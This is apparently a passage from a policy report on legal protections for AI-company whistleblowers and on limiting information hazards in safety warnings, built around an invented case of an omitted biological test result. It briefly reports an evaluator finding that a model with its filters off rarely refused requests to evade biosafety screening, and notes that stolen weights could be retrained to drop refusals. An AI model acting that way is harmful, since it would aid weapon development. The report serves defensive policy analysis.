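Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these protections by early December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. Two broader AI proposals, the draft Great American AI Act and a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, also include whistleblower provisions. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor as of September.

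*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's protections would survive. One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. The employee in the invented case might then be able to report the result to an official in the same building, or the official might already have seen it. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

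### Immunity for trade secrets

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law for two kinds of disclosure. A person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal.

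This is the only American rule discussed here that expressly lets an employee reveal an algorithmic secret. Suppose the company claims that further training removed the model's biological ability, and the employee knows that the training method couldn't have removed it. The employee could explain the method to the attorney general in confidence, as long as the purpose was to report a misleading statement.

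The immunity covers only reports of suspected violations, so it doesn't protect an employee who reports a method that is dangerous but legal. For example, an employee may think it reckless to adopt a design that hides more of a model's reasoning, but be unable to name a law it breaks. The immunity then doesn't apply, even to a confidential report to an official. It might apply in California if the company had promised in its published safety framework to keep the reasoning readable.

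The immunity also doesn't excuse an employee for breaking into a computer system, and it doesn't stop the company from dismissing them. Because of the exclusion in section 1102.5, an employee in California could be protected from a trade secret lawsuit over a report to the attorney general but still have a weak case for getting their job back.

### What the OpenAI agreements forbade

A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, whether or not the facts behind it are secret. In the invented case, a non-disclosure agreement might stop a former employee from telling a friend the test score. A non-disparagement agreement might stop the same person from writing that the company is careless about biology, even if they based the claim only on the company's published reports.

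The exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024 contained both kinds of promise. Its non-disparagement terms covered even criticism based on public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). Such terms do nothing to keep weights or methods secret. OpenAI promised not to enforce them, but Bullock and Arnold point out that the law that let OpenAI propose them did not change.

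Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, their letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up rewards for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

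The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule by imposing an agreement that discourages such reports, even if it never enforces the agreement. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

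S. 1792 would do less, because it would only stop a company from using an agreement to take away an employee's rights under the bill. An employee who had read the agreement but not the statute might still keep quiet. Sayidali and colleagues cite a GAO finding from March 2026 that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. They want Congress to copy the SEC's approach. SB 53 already comes close for covered employees, since it forbids developers from entering into contracts that prevent protected disclosures. The draft of SB 53 that the Institute for Law and AI examined banned only rules and policies, and the institute warned that it would probably not cover individual agreements.

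The SEC rule is of limited use for safety warnings because it covers only disclosures about possible securities violations. A hidden biological result might qualify if the company misled investors about it, for example by telling them that no model had reached a dangerous threshold. Leaving the result out of a government report wouldn't be enough unless the omission also misled investors.

### Europe's path to public disclosure

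The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group, including workers, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and shareholders. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. People may report inside the company, to a national authority or to an EU body such as the AI Office.

They may also go public if they reported to an authority first and it took no appropriate action in time, which usually means within three months. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively, for instance because evidence may disappear.

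The directive also protects people who report properly from liability for disclosing confidential information, including trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They aren't liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. The directive doesn't cover classified information.

An engineer in the company's Paris office can use these rules far more easily than a colleague in San Francisco, because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries and a French court would have little power over a dismissal in California. Either engineer's disclosure would also have to concern a breach of EU law, and leaving a result out of a report to the US government is not one. The omitted result would have to matter for the company's duties under the AI Act, which is harder to show for a model the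 company has not released.

The seven sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Whom it protects | Subject | Recipients | Confidential material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California section 1102.5** | Employees | Suspected violation of any law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Excludes breaches of trade secrecy |
| **SB 53** | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, responsible colleagues | No express rule |
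| **New York section 740** | Employees and individual contractors, current and former | Suspected violation of law; substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, public bodies | No express rule |
| **S. 1792** (not enacted) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Federal violations, neglected dangers, security lapses | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | "Lawful" acts only |
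| **Defend Trade Secrets Act** | Any individual, against liability only | Suspected violation of law | American officials, attorneys, courts under seal | Trade secrets, in confidence |
| **SEC Rule 21F-17** | Any individual | Possible securities violation | SEC staff | Limits what confidentiality agreements can forbid |
| **EU directive with the AI Act** | Workers, contractors, volunteers, applicants and others | Breaches of EU law | Company channels, authorities, EU bodies; the public under conditions | Whatever is necessary to reveal the breach |

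### Six people the employee might tell

Suppose the employee in the invented case works in California and reasonably believes that the company's report broke SB 53. The employee wants to disclose the score, the date and the omission, and perhaps the training method.

| Recipient | Protection from retaliation today | Protection under S. 1792 | Immunity for the training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager** | Yes | Yes | Not needed if the manager may see it |
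| **State attorney general** | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| **Congress** | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| **EU AI Office** | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| **Outside evaluator** | No | No | No |
| **Journalist** | No | No | No |

Telling a manager is legally easiest, but the manager may be one of the people who left the result out. California law doesn't require the employee to try a manager first.

Current law gives the strongest protection to disclosures made to the state attorney general. SB 53 names the office, section 1102.5 covers it as a government agency, and the trade secret immunity covers disclosures to state officials. S. 1792 is less clear, because "the Attorney General" in a federal bill normally means the federal one. The state office probably qualifies under the bill as a law enforcement agency, but Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name state attorneys general.

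Section 1102.5 expressly protects giving information to a public body conducting an investigation. A congressional committee that has opened an inquiry fits that description better than a single representative who receives an unsolicited email. S. 1792 would remove the doubt by covering disclosures to any member of Congress.

California's laws were not written to cover disclosures to the EU AI Office. The office is clearly not a federal authority under SB 53. A lawyer could argue that it is a "government agency" under section 1102.5, but that argument is too uncertain for an employee to risk a career on. The trade secret immunity covers disclosures to American officials, not foreign ones.

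None of the American lists of recipients includes outside evaluators. Even the EU directive fits awkwardly, since a private conversation with a safety group is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public. If the company has authorized the conversation, the employee isn't breaching confidentiality, but no statute specifically forbids the company to punish them for it. The trade secret immunity covers disclosures made to officials "indirectly", so it might protect an employee who has an evaluator carry a sealed report to the attorney general. Using an attorney would be much safer because the Act names attorneys.

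Courts have been strict about disclosures to journalists. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of public companies who report fraud. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against them. The Act lists federal agencies, Congress and supervisors as protected recipients, and the court declined to add the press. The court would probably read the similar list in S. 1792 the same way.

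### When an employee takes documents

An employee may not be believed without copies of the evidence of the omission, but may lose protection by making them. None of the American anti-retaliation laws above has a clear rule on copying documents. S. 1792 protects "lawful" acts of providing information but does not specify when copying a company's files is lawful. Courts have addressed this question in fraud and discrimination cases, where they tend to ask whether the employee behaved reasonably.

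The appeals court that decided the Boeing case also decided *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, a defence contractor, of defrauding the government. Shortly before leaving, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of files, including trade secrets and privileged legal messages. The company sued her for breach of contract and won. The court saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers but did not decide whether one existed. It held that even if one did, she would have had to explain why taking these documents was reasonably necessary, and that she had copied far too much. An AI company would have even more reason to treat such a copy as theft, because that much data could include a small model's weights.

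In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), an employee suing over unequal pay gave her lawyers confidential files about policyholders. The files had nothing to do with pay, but she said they would help her remember how the company had retaliated against her. A different federal appeals court found the disclosure unreasonable, partly because she could have kept notes instead, and let her dismissal stand.

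In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's highest court restored a multimillion-dollar verdict for Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive who had copied more than 1,800 pages for her sex discrimination case and given them to her lawyers. The court held that the company could have punished her for taking documents, but not for her lawyer's use of one of them when questioning a witness.

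*Niswander* and *Quinlan* set out overlapping lists of factors:

- how the employee came across the document, in the course of work or by searching for it;
- whom the employee gave it to;
- how sensitive it was and how relevant to the claim;
- why the employee needed a copy, and whether notes would have preserved the evidence;
- what the company's confidentiality policy required, and how clearly.

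*Quinlan* adds two factors, the disruption to the employer's business and the purpose of the law the employee relies on. None of these decisions binds a court hearing a case under SB 53, but the factors give a fair idea of what a judge would consider.

The employee in the invented case does best to take notes rather than copies and let an official with legal powers demand the original. If the employee reasonably fears that somebody will delete the original, the employee has a better argument for copying the page with the score and the deleted passage of the draft, and giving them only to an attorney. The whole results folder also contains the test questions and the model's answers, which the employee doesn't need to prove an omission, so a court would probably view a copy of the folder much as the judges viewed Cafasso's.

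Even an employee with a good argument may be in court for months. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his attorney. He invoked the trade secret immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the facts that would support the immunity had not yet been established. The judge also ordered him to give up the documents.

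### The argument over outside safety groups

After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes him as saying that disclosures to outside safety organizations "probably shouldn't be" protected. He took no firm position on the dismissals because he didn't know what the three had shared.

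Bullock generally favours more protection for whistleblowers. He and Arnold want the law to cover dangers that break no rule, and on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* he said that, at most, S. 1792 "doesn't go far enough". But he objects to the choice of recipient. In their article, he and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors without punishment. The Institute for Law and AI adds that a company could obtain a rival's weights and methods by hiring an employee with access to them, and that public disclosures about dangerous capabilities might help others reproduce them.

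Gitau and colleagues, who wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, two nonprofits, want S. 1792 to protect some public disclosures. An employee would qualify in any of three situations:

- official or internal channels have failed to act within a reasonable time;
- the employee reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
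- the employee reasonably believes that using those channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence.

Ganz and Koch, two of the four authors, propose less in their guide from the same month. They write that international best practice protects public disclosure in urgent cases, but that they would not recommend such protection for the United States because it is unprecedented there. That overstates the novelty. The Whistleblower Protection Act covered MacLean's disclosure to a reporter, and in 1982 a federal court in Kansas held that the workplace safety law could protect a worker who had talked to a newspaper. Protecting private-sector staff who go to the press about AI would extend these precedents considerably.

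The two sides also agree that the law should protect evaluators who find a danger themselves. The Institute for Law and AI wants it to protect outside testers who report risks confidentially to the government, and Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to cover anyone with written permission to access a non-public AI system. Neither change would allow employees to disclose information to evaluators.

Bullock's position is strongest on algorithmic secrets, because an outside group may have poor security or be a front for spies. Once the group learns a training method, a court can't take that knowledge back. The proposal from Gitau and colleagues has a serious weakness here, because it excludes classified information but not trade secrets or hazardous technical content. Its third condition is also easy to meet, since many employees who consider reporting have some reason to fear retaliation. The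 bill's limit to "lawful" acts might still exclude publishing a trade secret, but employees and companies shouldn't have to guess whether it does.

The same argument is much weaker against disclosing a test score, which is of little use to a rival. Bullock's rule depends on who hears a disclosure, even though the danger to secrets depends mostly on what the employee reveals. His rule is simpler to apply, but it denies protection to an employee who tells an evaluator one harmless sentence.

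It also leaves the employee no protected way to warn anyone outside government if officials do nothing, as happened to MacLean before he spoke to a reporter. Officials may lack the expertise to understand a warning about AI or the powers to act on it. Under Bullock's approach, the employee could keep writing to other officials and to Congress, which has some value, but would risk dismissal by telling anyone else.

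An employee can't easily tell whether an agency has failed to act, though. The agency may have privately had the company fix the model but be unable to say so. An employee who hears nothing for three months could then go public about a problem that no longer exists. If the law lets employees go public when officials fail to act, it therefore also needs to require officials to reply. The EU directive requires acknowledgement within 7 days and feedback generally within 3 months, and Ganz and Koch recommend similar deadlines for American agencies.

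A narrower version of the AIWI proposal would answer much of Bullock's objection. The employee would go to officials first and could give them any trade secrets needed to explain the concern, even if the danger involved no violation of law. If officials gave no substantive reply by the deadline, the law would protect a disclosure to an evaluator or a journalist, but only of safety evidence and facts about decisions. It would not protect disclosing weights, training methods, security details or hazardous technical content to them. In an emergency, the employee could go to an evaluator or a journalist without waiting for the deadline, under the same limits on content.

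This would work well for the omitted biological result, which needs only one sentence, but poorly for a dangerous training method that officials had ignored, because the public would hear the warning without the details needed to check it. Allowing the employee to explain the method to one evaluator with strong security would help, but it would put the secret at some risk. Bullock would presumably refuse that exception. The case for the exception depends on how often officials ignore serious warnings about AI, and nobody has enough experience with SB 53 yet to know.

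## When a warning spreads the danger it describes

An employee's disclosure can have full legal protection and still do harm if the evidence in it helps somebody make a weapon or break into computer systems. Protection under most whistleblower laws depends on who receives the report and which law the company may have broken. These laws give little guidance on how much dangerous detail a report should contain.

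### Four kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm by spreading. Four of these hazards matter most for warnings about AI, and the omitted biological result can illustrate each of them harmlessly.

| Hazard | What creates the risk | Harmless example from the employee's warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Specific details that someone can use directly | "I attach the model's full answers." |
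| **Idea** | A general approach, without the details | "The score jumped when the testers let the model check its own work." |
| **Attention** | Pointing out one possibility among many, even a known one | "Of the ten tasks, this is the one to worry about." |
| **Template** | A pattern that others can copy | "This is how the testers divided the work with the model." |

Bostrom's examples of data hazards include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can be dangerous without such detail. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and even a demonstration that something is possible can help. Removing the data from a warning therefore protects better against amateurs than against a state weapons programme, whose scientists can work out the details themselves.

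Attention hazards exist because there are many ways to do harm and an attacker has to search for an effective one. A warning that singles one out shortens the search, even if every fact in it is already public. The employee's one-sentence warning carries a little of this risk. Naming the biological task the model did best would add much more, and few people need to know which task it was.

Bostrom describes template hazards more loosely, as the risk that people imitate a pattern, such as a bad role model. An account of how the testers organised a long task could help someone get more out of a similar model, even with all the biology removed. An account of how managers narrowed the report's scope until it excluded the result might also teach other companies to do the same. But investigators need to know how the managers did it, and the risk seems small.

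Clumsy attempts at secrecy can create attention hazards too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An AI company that sues over a vague warning, or visibly searches for its source, may convince people that the warning was important.

Bostrom deliberately left open how serious these hazards are and how they compare with the benefits of information. Finding an information hazard in a document is therefore not enough to justify keeping the document secret.

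### Harm to the public and harm to the company

When a company calls a disclosure harmful, it may mean that the public would be less safe or that the company would lose money. Bostrom distinguishes "enemy hazards", information that strengthens an enemy, from "competitiveness hazards", information that strengthens a competitor. Competitiveness hazards include the loss of intellectual property.

A simple way to tell them apart is to consider who receives the information. The transcripts of the biological test would do little harm if only honest rivals got them, but could be very dangerous if an attacker with no product to sell did. A method for running a chatbot more cheaply would do more harm in the hands of rivals than in the hands of such an attacker. A method for training much more capable models can be both kinds of hazard, because the rival may be a hostile state.

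Commercial secrecy can even make the public less safe. Stella Biderman, a researcher who had worked on filtering dangerous biology out of training data, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing details of their training because of competition and copyright risks. If one of them has found a good filter, a rival that learned about it could build a safer model.

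The company's losses are real, and trade secret law exists to prevent them. But an employee judging whether a disclosure is too dangerous should not count those losses, because otherwise a valuable enough secret would outweigh any warning.

### When more detail is worth adding

Adding detail to a warning makes sense when

*rise in the chance of a remedy × harm averted > rise in the chance of misuse × damage from misuse*

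Suppose the employee in the invented case has told an official that the model passed the test and that the report omits the result. This gives a 0.30 chance that somebody fixes the problem. Adding the full evidence, including the test questions and the model's answers, would raise the chance to 0.50. Fixing the problem would avert 100 units of expected harm, so adding the evidence is worth 0.20 × 100 = 20 units.

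An attacker who obtained and misused the evidence would cause 2,000 units of damage. The chance of that is 0.1 percent if the employee adds nothing, and otherwise depends on where the evidence goes. One possible destination is a secure enclave, a controlled room or computer system where authorised people can inspect material but cannot take copies away.

| Where the evidence goes | Chance of misuse | Expected loss | Gain minus loss |
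|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure enclave** | 0.2% | 2 | +18 |
| **Ordinary office** | 1% | 18 | +2 |
| **The public** | 20% | 398 | −378 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the channel can matter more than the wording. Suppose the employee cuts the most dangerous passages, which halves the added risk of misuse but makes the warning less convincing, so the chance of a remedy rises only to 0.45. The gain is then 15. In the ordinary office the loss falls to 9, which leaves a net gain of 6, still far less than the net gain from sharing the uncut evidence in the enclave. In public the loss is still 199.

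By the same arithmetic, the one-sentence warning is worth giving. If there were a 0.05 chance of a remedy under silence, the warning would gain 25 units. It would lose only 2 units even if it caused the entire 0.1 percent chance of misuse.

### Where the rule fails

Nobody knows the real probabilities. If the chance of misuse in the ordinary office were 1.2 percent instead of 1, the loss would be 22 and the employee should hold the evidence back, but no one could measure a difference that small. The enclave is a safer choice because the added risk would have to be ten times the estimate before the loss matched the gain. But if the harm from misuse were 20,000 units instead of 2,000, the loss would equal the gain even in the enclave. The rule is most useful when one option is better by a wide margin.

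The person making the estimate may also want a particular answer. A manager who left the result out of the report could put the chance of misuse in the office at 2 percent, which turns a net gain of 2 into a net loss of 18. An employee who has risked a career on the warning may be just as wrong about the chance of a remedy. The problem grows when several people have the same evidence and any of them can publish it, an effect philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten employees independently has a 10 percent chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one does.

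An outsider can check such judgements without the public seeing the details. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public version, so METR could judge whether those passages weakened the report's conclusions.

The rule also misleads people who count misuse that would have happened anyway. If attackers already have the information, publishing it adds little risk, and secrecy mainly keeps defenders uninformed. Such cases seem to be increasingly common with software flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held, unfixed flaws each year. But in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period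 of secrecy ended. One case can't establish a new rate, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also describes rediscovery as becoming more common as models improve.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

A public report of a software flaw warns users but also shows attackers what to exploit. Researchers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure: they tell the software's maker privately and set a date on which they will publish. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the steps for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027:

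1. Anthropic sends the maker a report that a human researcher has checked, with a suggested fix where possible.
2. If the maker doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
3. Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or when a fix comes out, if that is sooner. A maker that is making progress may get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days.
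4. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

Without a deadline, a maker could leave a flaw unfixed for as long as the finder kept quiet. The usual deadline has been 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to wait another 30 days after a fix before publishing the details. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a maker released a fix on day 47, the team published the details on day 77.

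In July 2025 the team began to release some information earlier. About a week after reporting a flaw, it would name the maker, the product and the date the deadline expired, while still withholding the technical details (Willis, 2025). This closely resembles the employee's one-sentence warning. The public learns that a problem exists and when to expect an answer, but attackers also learn which product to examine.

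Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026, because AI models now find flaws quickly. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the maker had fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Makers had objected that an abrupt cut would expose users to attacks through unfixed flaws and might push staff to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones. Some makers might also decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. The team therefore chose to phase in the change.

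The two organisations disagree about whether to keep a flaw's details secret after the flaw is fixed. Silvanovich argues that the extra 30 days of secrecy no longer help, because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Anthropic still waits before publishing details, though it has shortened the wait from 45 days to 30. The data that Lbath and colleagues collected are inconclusive. In demonstrations, AI models have produced working attacks from public fixes within hours, but recorded attacks have not started coming noticeably sooner after disclosure.

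### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosing a flaw made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. The finding is relevant to disclosure deadlines because they work through the threat of publication, although the study measured the effect of publication itself.

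Project Zero's own figures are encouraging. Google (2015) reported that makers fixed 85 percent of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95 percent of the 73 that the team reported after October 1, 2014. Both figures leave out flaws that were still open, which inflates the more recent one. Schoen (2022) found that the average repair time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Schoen cautioned that the samples were small, that the team's choice of targets might explain some of the change, and that makers may treat Project Zero's reports as more urgent than other people's.

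The Zero Day Initiative, another disclosure programme, gives makers 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians are just under the deadline and much longer than the 61-day average that Schoen found under a 90-day deadline. The comparison is rough because the flaws and makers differ, but many makers seem to work to whatever deadline they have.

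A deadline doesn't give software maintainers more staff to fix flaws. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about 12 percent. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed the flaws in 5 to 26 percent of the reports they received in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 percent in smaller, selected sets. When the makers of software with some serious flaws missed the 90-day deadline, Anthropic gave them another 30 days.

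Publishing too early also does harm. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* covers a study of 473 exploited flaws. The study found that releasing attack code before a fix gave criminals a head start without creating urgency. According to SC Magazine, organisations had fixed a median of 46.3 percent of their systems after three months when the attack code came first, and 49.1 percent when the fix came first. Arora and colleagues studied how fast makers release fixes, not how fast customers install them, so their findings don't contradict these.

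A deadline for officials to answer an AI warning would probably help in the same way, if the office receiving it had enough experts to investigate.

### Why a dangerous capability often has no patch

Once most users have installed a fix for a software flaw, publishing the details does much less harm. A dangerous capability is harder to remove, because the model learned it in training and it may depend on the same knowledge that makes the model useful to honest scientists. The company can filter requests, limit who may use the model, or train it to refuse, but these measures restrict access to the capability without removing it.

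SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a successful repair of this limited kind. In October 2026 SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested an early variant of OpenAI's model with its separate biological filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading safety screening, though variants with the full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every such request. SecureBio published its findings on December 2, about two weeks after the model's release. The model remained highly capable in biology, however, and someone who stole the weights could train it to stop refusing.

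Other developers may also build the same ability. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. Four months later, another developer released GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download. Lbath and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete working attacks in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. They conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of such abilities by only months. That delay still helps if defenders use it to fix software flaws, but such fixes don't protect people against a pathogen.

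A warning about a biological capability therefore can't follow the practice for software flaws, where the technical details eventually become public. Even if officials miss a deadline and the employee tells the public that they missed it, the transcripts should stay secret, because publishing them would help attackers without helping the public protect itself.

### What AI companies have held back

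Anthropic has both published and withheld findings about cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic published these attacks in July and noted that they did not affect any system in use. In the decision rule's terms, the damage from misuse was close to zero.

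On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Ferris (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* that both companies are withholding the details. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the remedy is to move to newer standards that rely on different mathematics. The companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, far beyond any 30-day deadline.

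The announcement is itself an idea hazard, because other laboratories learn from it that there is something to find. The companies were probably right to make it anyway, since people won't replace their encryption unless they know they need to. But because of the secrecy, outside cryptographers can't check the companies' assurance that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview drew more criticism. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the head of the company's testing team said the model could find tens of thousands of flaws and write attacks that exploit them. OpenAI was planning a similarly limited release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic's broader reason was a fear that attackers would use such models against banking, medical care, energy and transport. Tom's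 Hardware reported that, at the time, makers had completely fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found.

InfoQ (2026) quoted sceptics who suspected the model was too expensive to offer widely, or that the secrecy was marketing. They recalled that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2, a far weaker model, over safety concerns. Later results support Anthropic's stated reason, though they don't rule out cost or publicity as additional motives. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models reported, and confirmed 94 percent of them.

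Another dispute concerned what Anthropic's partners could reveal about the flaws they found using the model. Tech Brew reported that, according to Anthropic, the partners had first asked for the confidentiality agreements. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company's chief executive amid concern in Congress that limits on sharing cyber risks could weaken other organisations' defences. Anthropic loosened the rules, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* notes that users may now share their findings with other firms, government agencies, software maintainers, journalists and the public. The critics had a strong case, because an organisation can't fix a flaw if nobody is allowed to tell it the flaw exists.

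In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had disrupted since December 2025 and said it had shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that five cases could have supported biological weapons development, and that two of those involved research that makes dangerous viruses more harmful or contagious. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

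Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such research is meant to do harm, which is a good reason not to publicly accuse anyone by name. It also cautioned that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objected that the company had blocked the activity voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist to protect the public. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Requiring Anthropic to give names and biological details to an official body able to investigate could meet both objections without making that information public.

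## How to remove secrets and hazards from a warning

A warning may need several versions, because an official who investigates an omitted test result needs more detail than the public does. Redaction means removing parts of a document, or making them more general, so that the author can share the rest. Starting from the claim and adding only what supports it is safer than blacking out whatever looks sensitive in a finished document, because a detail the author overlooks is left out instead of being disclosed.

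### Seven steps

Lawyers and government archivists already take most of these steps with other kinds of documents:

1. **State the claim in one sentence.** In the invented case, the model passed a biological test, the company knew, and its report to the government omits the result. An author who can't manage one sentence may have two separate warnings.
2. **List the facts that support the claim**, and note how the author knows each one. Reading a record is better evidence than hearing about it from a colleague.
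3. **Assign each fact to one of the six classes of sensitive information.** If a sentence mixes two classes, such as a score and the training change behind it, the author splits it.
4. **Drop or generalise what the claim doesn't need.** A fact can go if the claim would stand without it. For borderline details, the author weighs the better chance of a remedy against the added risk of misuse.
5. **Move the rest to a sealed annex for a named recipient.** "The authorities" could include an office with no secure storage. The main text mentions the annex and describes its contents in general terms.
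6. **Have a second person check the result.** This person reads the redacted version before the original and tries to state the claim, guess what is missing and guess who wrote it. Somebody who already knows the original fills in the gaps without noticing.
7. **Record each removal and the reason for it.** American courts expect something similar from a party that withholds privileged documents, which has to list them and give its grounds.

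Showing the original to a second person is itself a disclosure. In the United States, an attorney is the natural choice because federal trade secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to attorneys about suspected violations. But few attorneys can judge which biological details are dangerous, so the employee should keep those details out of the original too.

### The omitted result in three versions

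Suppose the employee starts with a full memo that lists where the company keeps the test questions and the model's answers but doesn't reproduce them. Copying them would create a hazard, and the *Cafasso* ruling shows how a court may treat an employee who copies more than the claim requires.

| In the full memo | Class | Version for the state attorney general | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 62 percent on September 14, against a threshold of 50 | Safety evidence | Kept | "Passed in September" |
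| Internal name and version of the model | Safety evidence | Kept | "An unreleased model" |
| Draft of October 2 with the result; final report of October 9 without it | Facts about decisions | Kept | "The report omits the result" |
| Names of the manager who cut the passage and a colleague who objected | Facts about decisions | Annex | Dropped |
| The task on which the model did best | Hazardous technical content | Dropped | Dropped |
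| Location of the questions and answers | Security detail | Annex | Dropped |
| List of the 40 people who can open the results | Security detail | Dropped | Dropped |
| Change in training before the score rose | Algorithmic secret | Held back for now | Dropped |
| The employee's job and how the employee knows | Identifies the author | Annex | Dropped |
| The employee's guess at the manager's motive | Opinion | Dropped | Dropped |

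The attorney general's version, with the model's name filled in, would read:

> On September 14 the company's unreleased model scored 62 percent on its test for dangerous biological capability, above the company's threshold of 50. A draft report of October 2 included this result. The report the company sent to the government on October 9 covers biological tests but does not include the result or say that anything was removed. The author has read all three records. A sealed annex gives their location and the names of two people who can confirm this account.

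An official could check this by demanding three records, without needing to know any biology. The public version is shorter and would name the company:

> In September an unreleased model passed the company's test for dangerous biological capability, and the company's report to the government omits the result.

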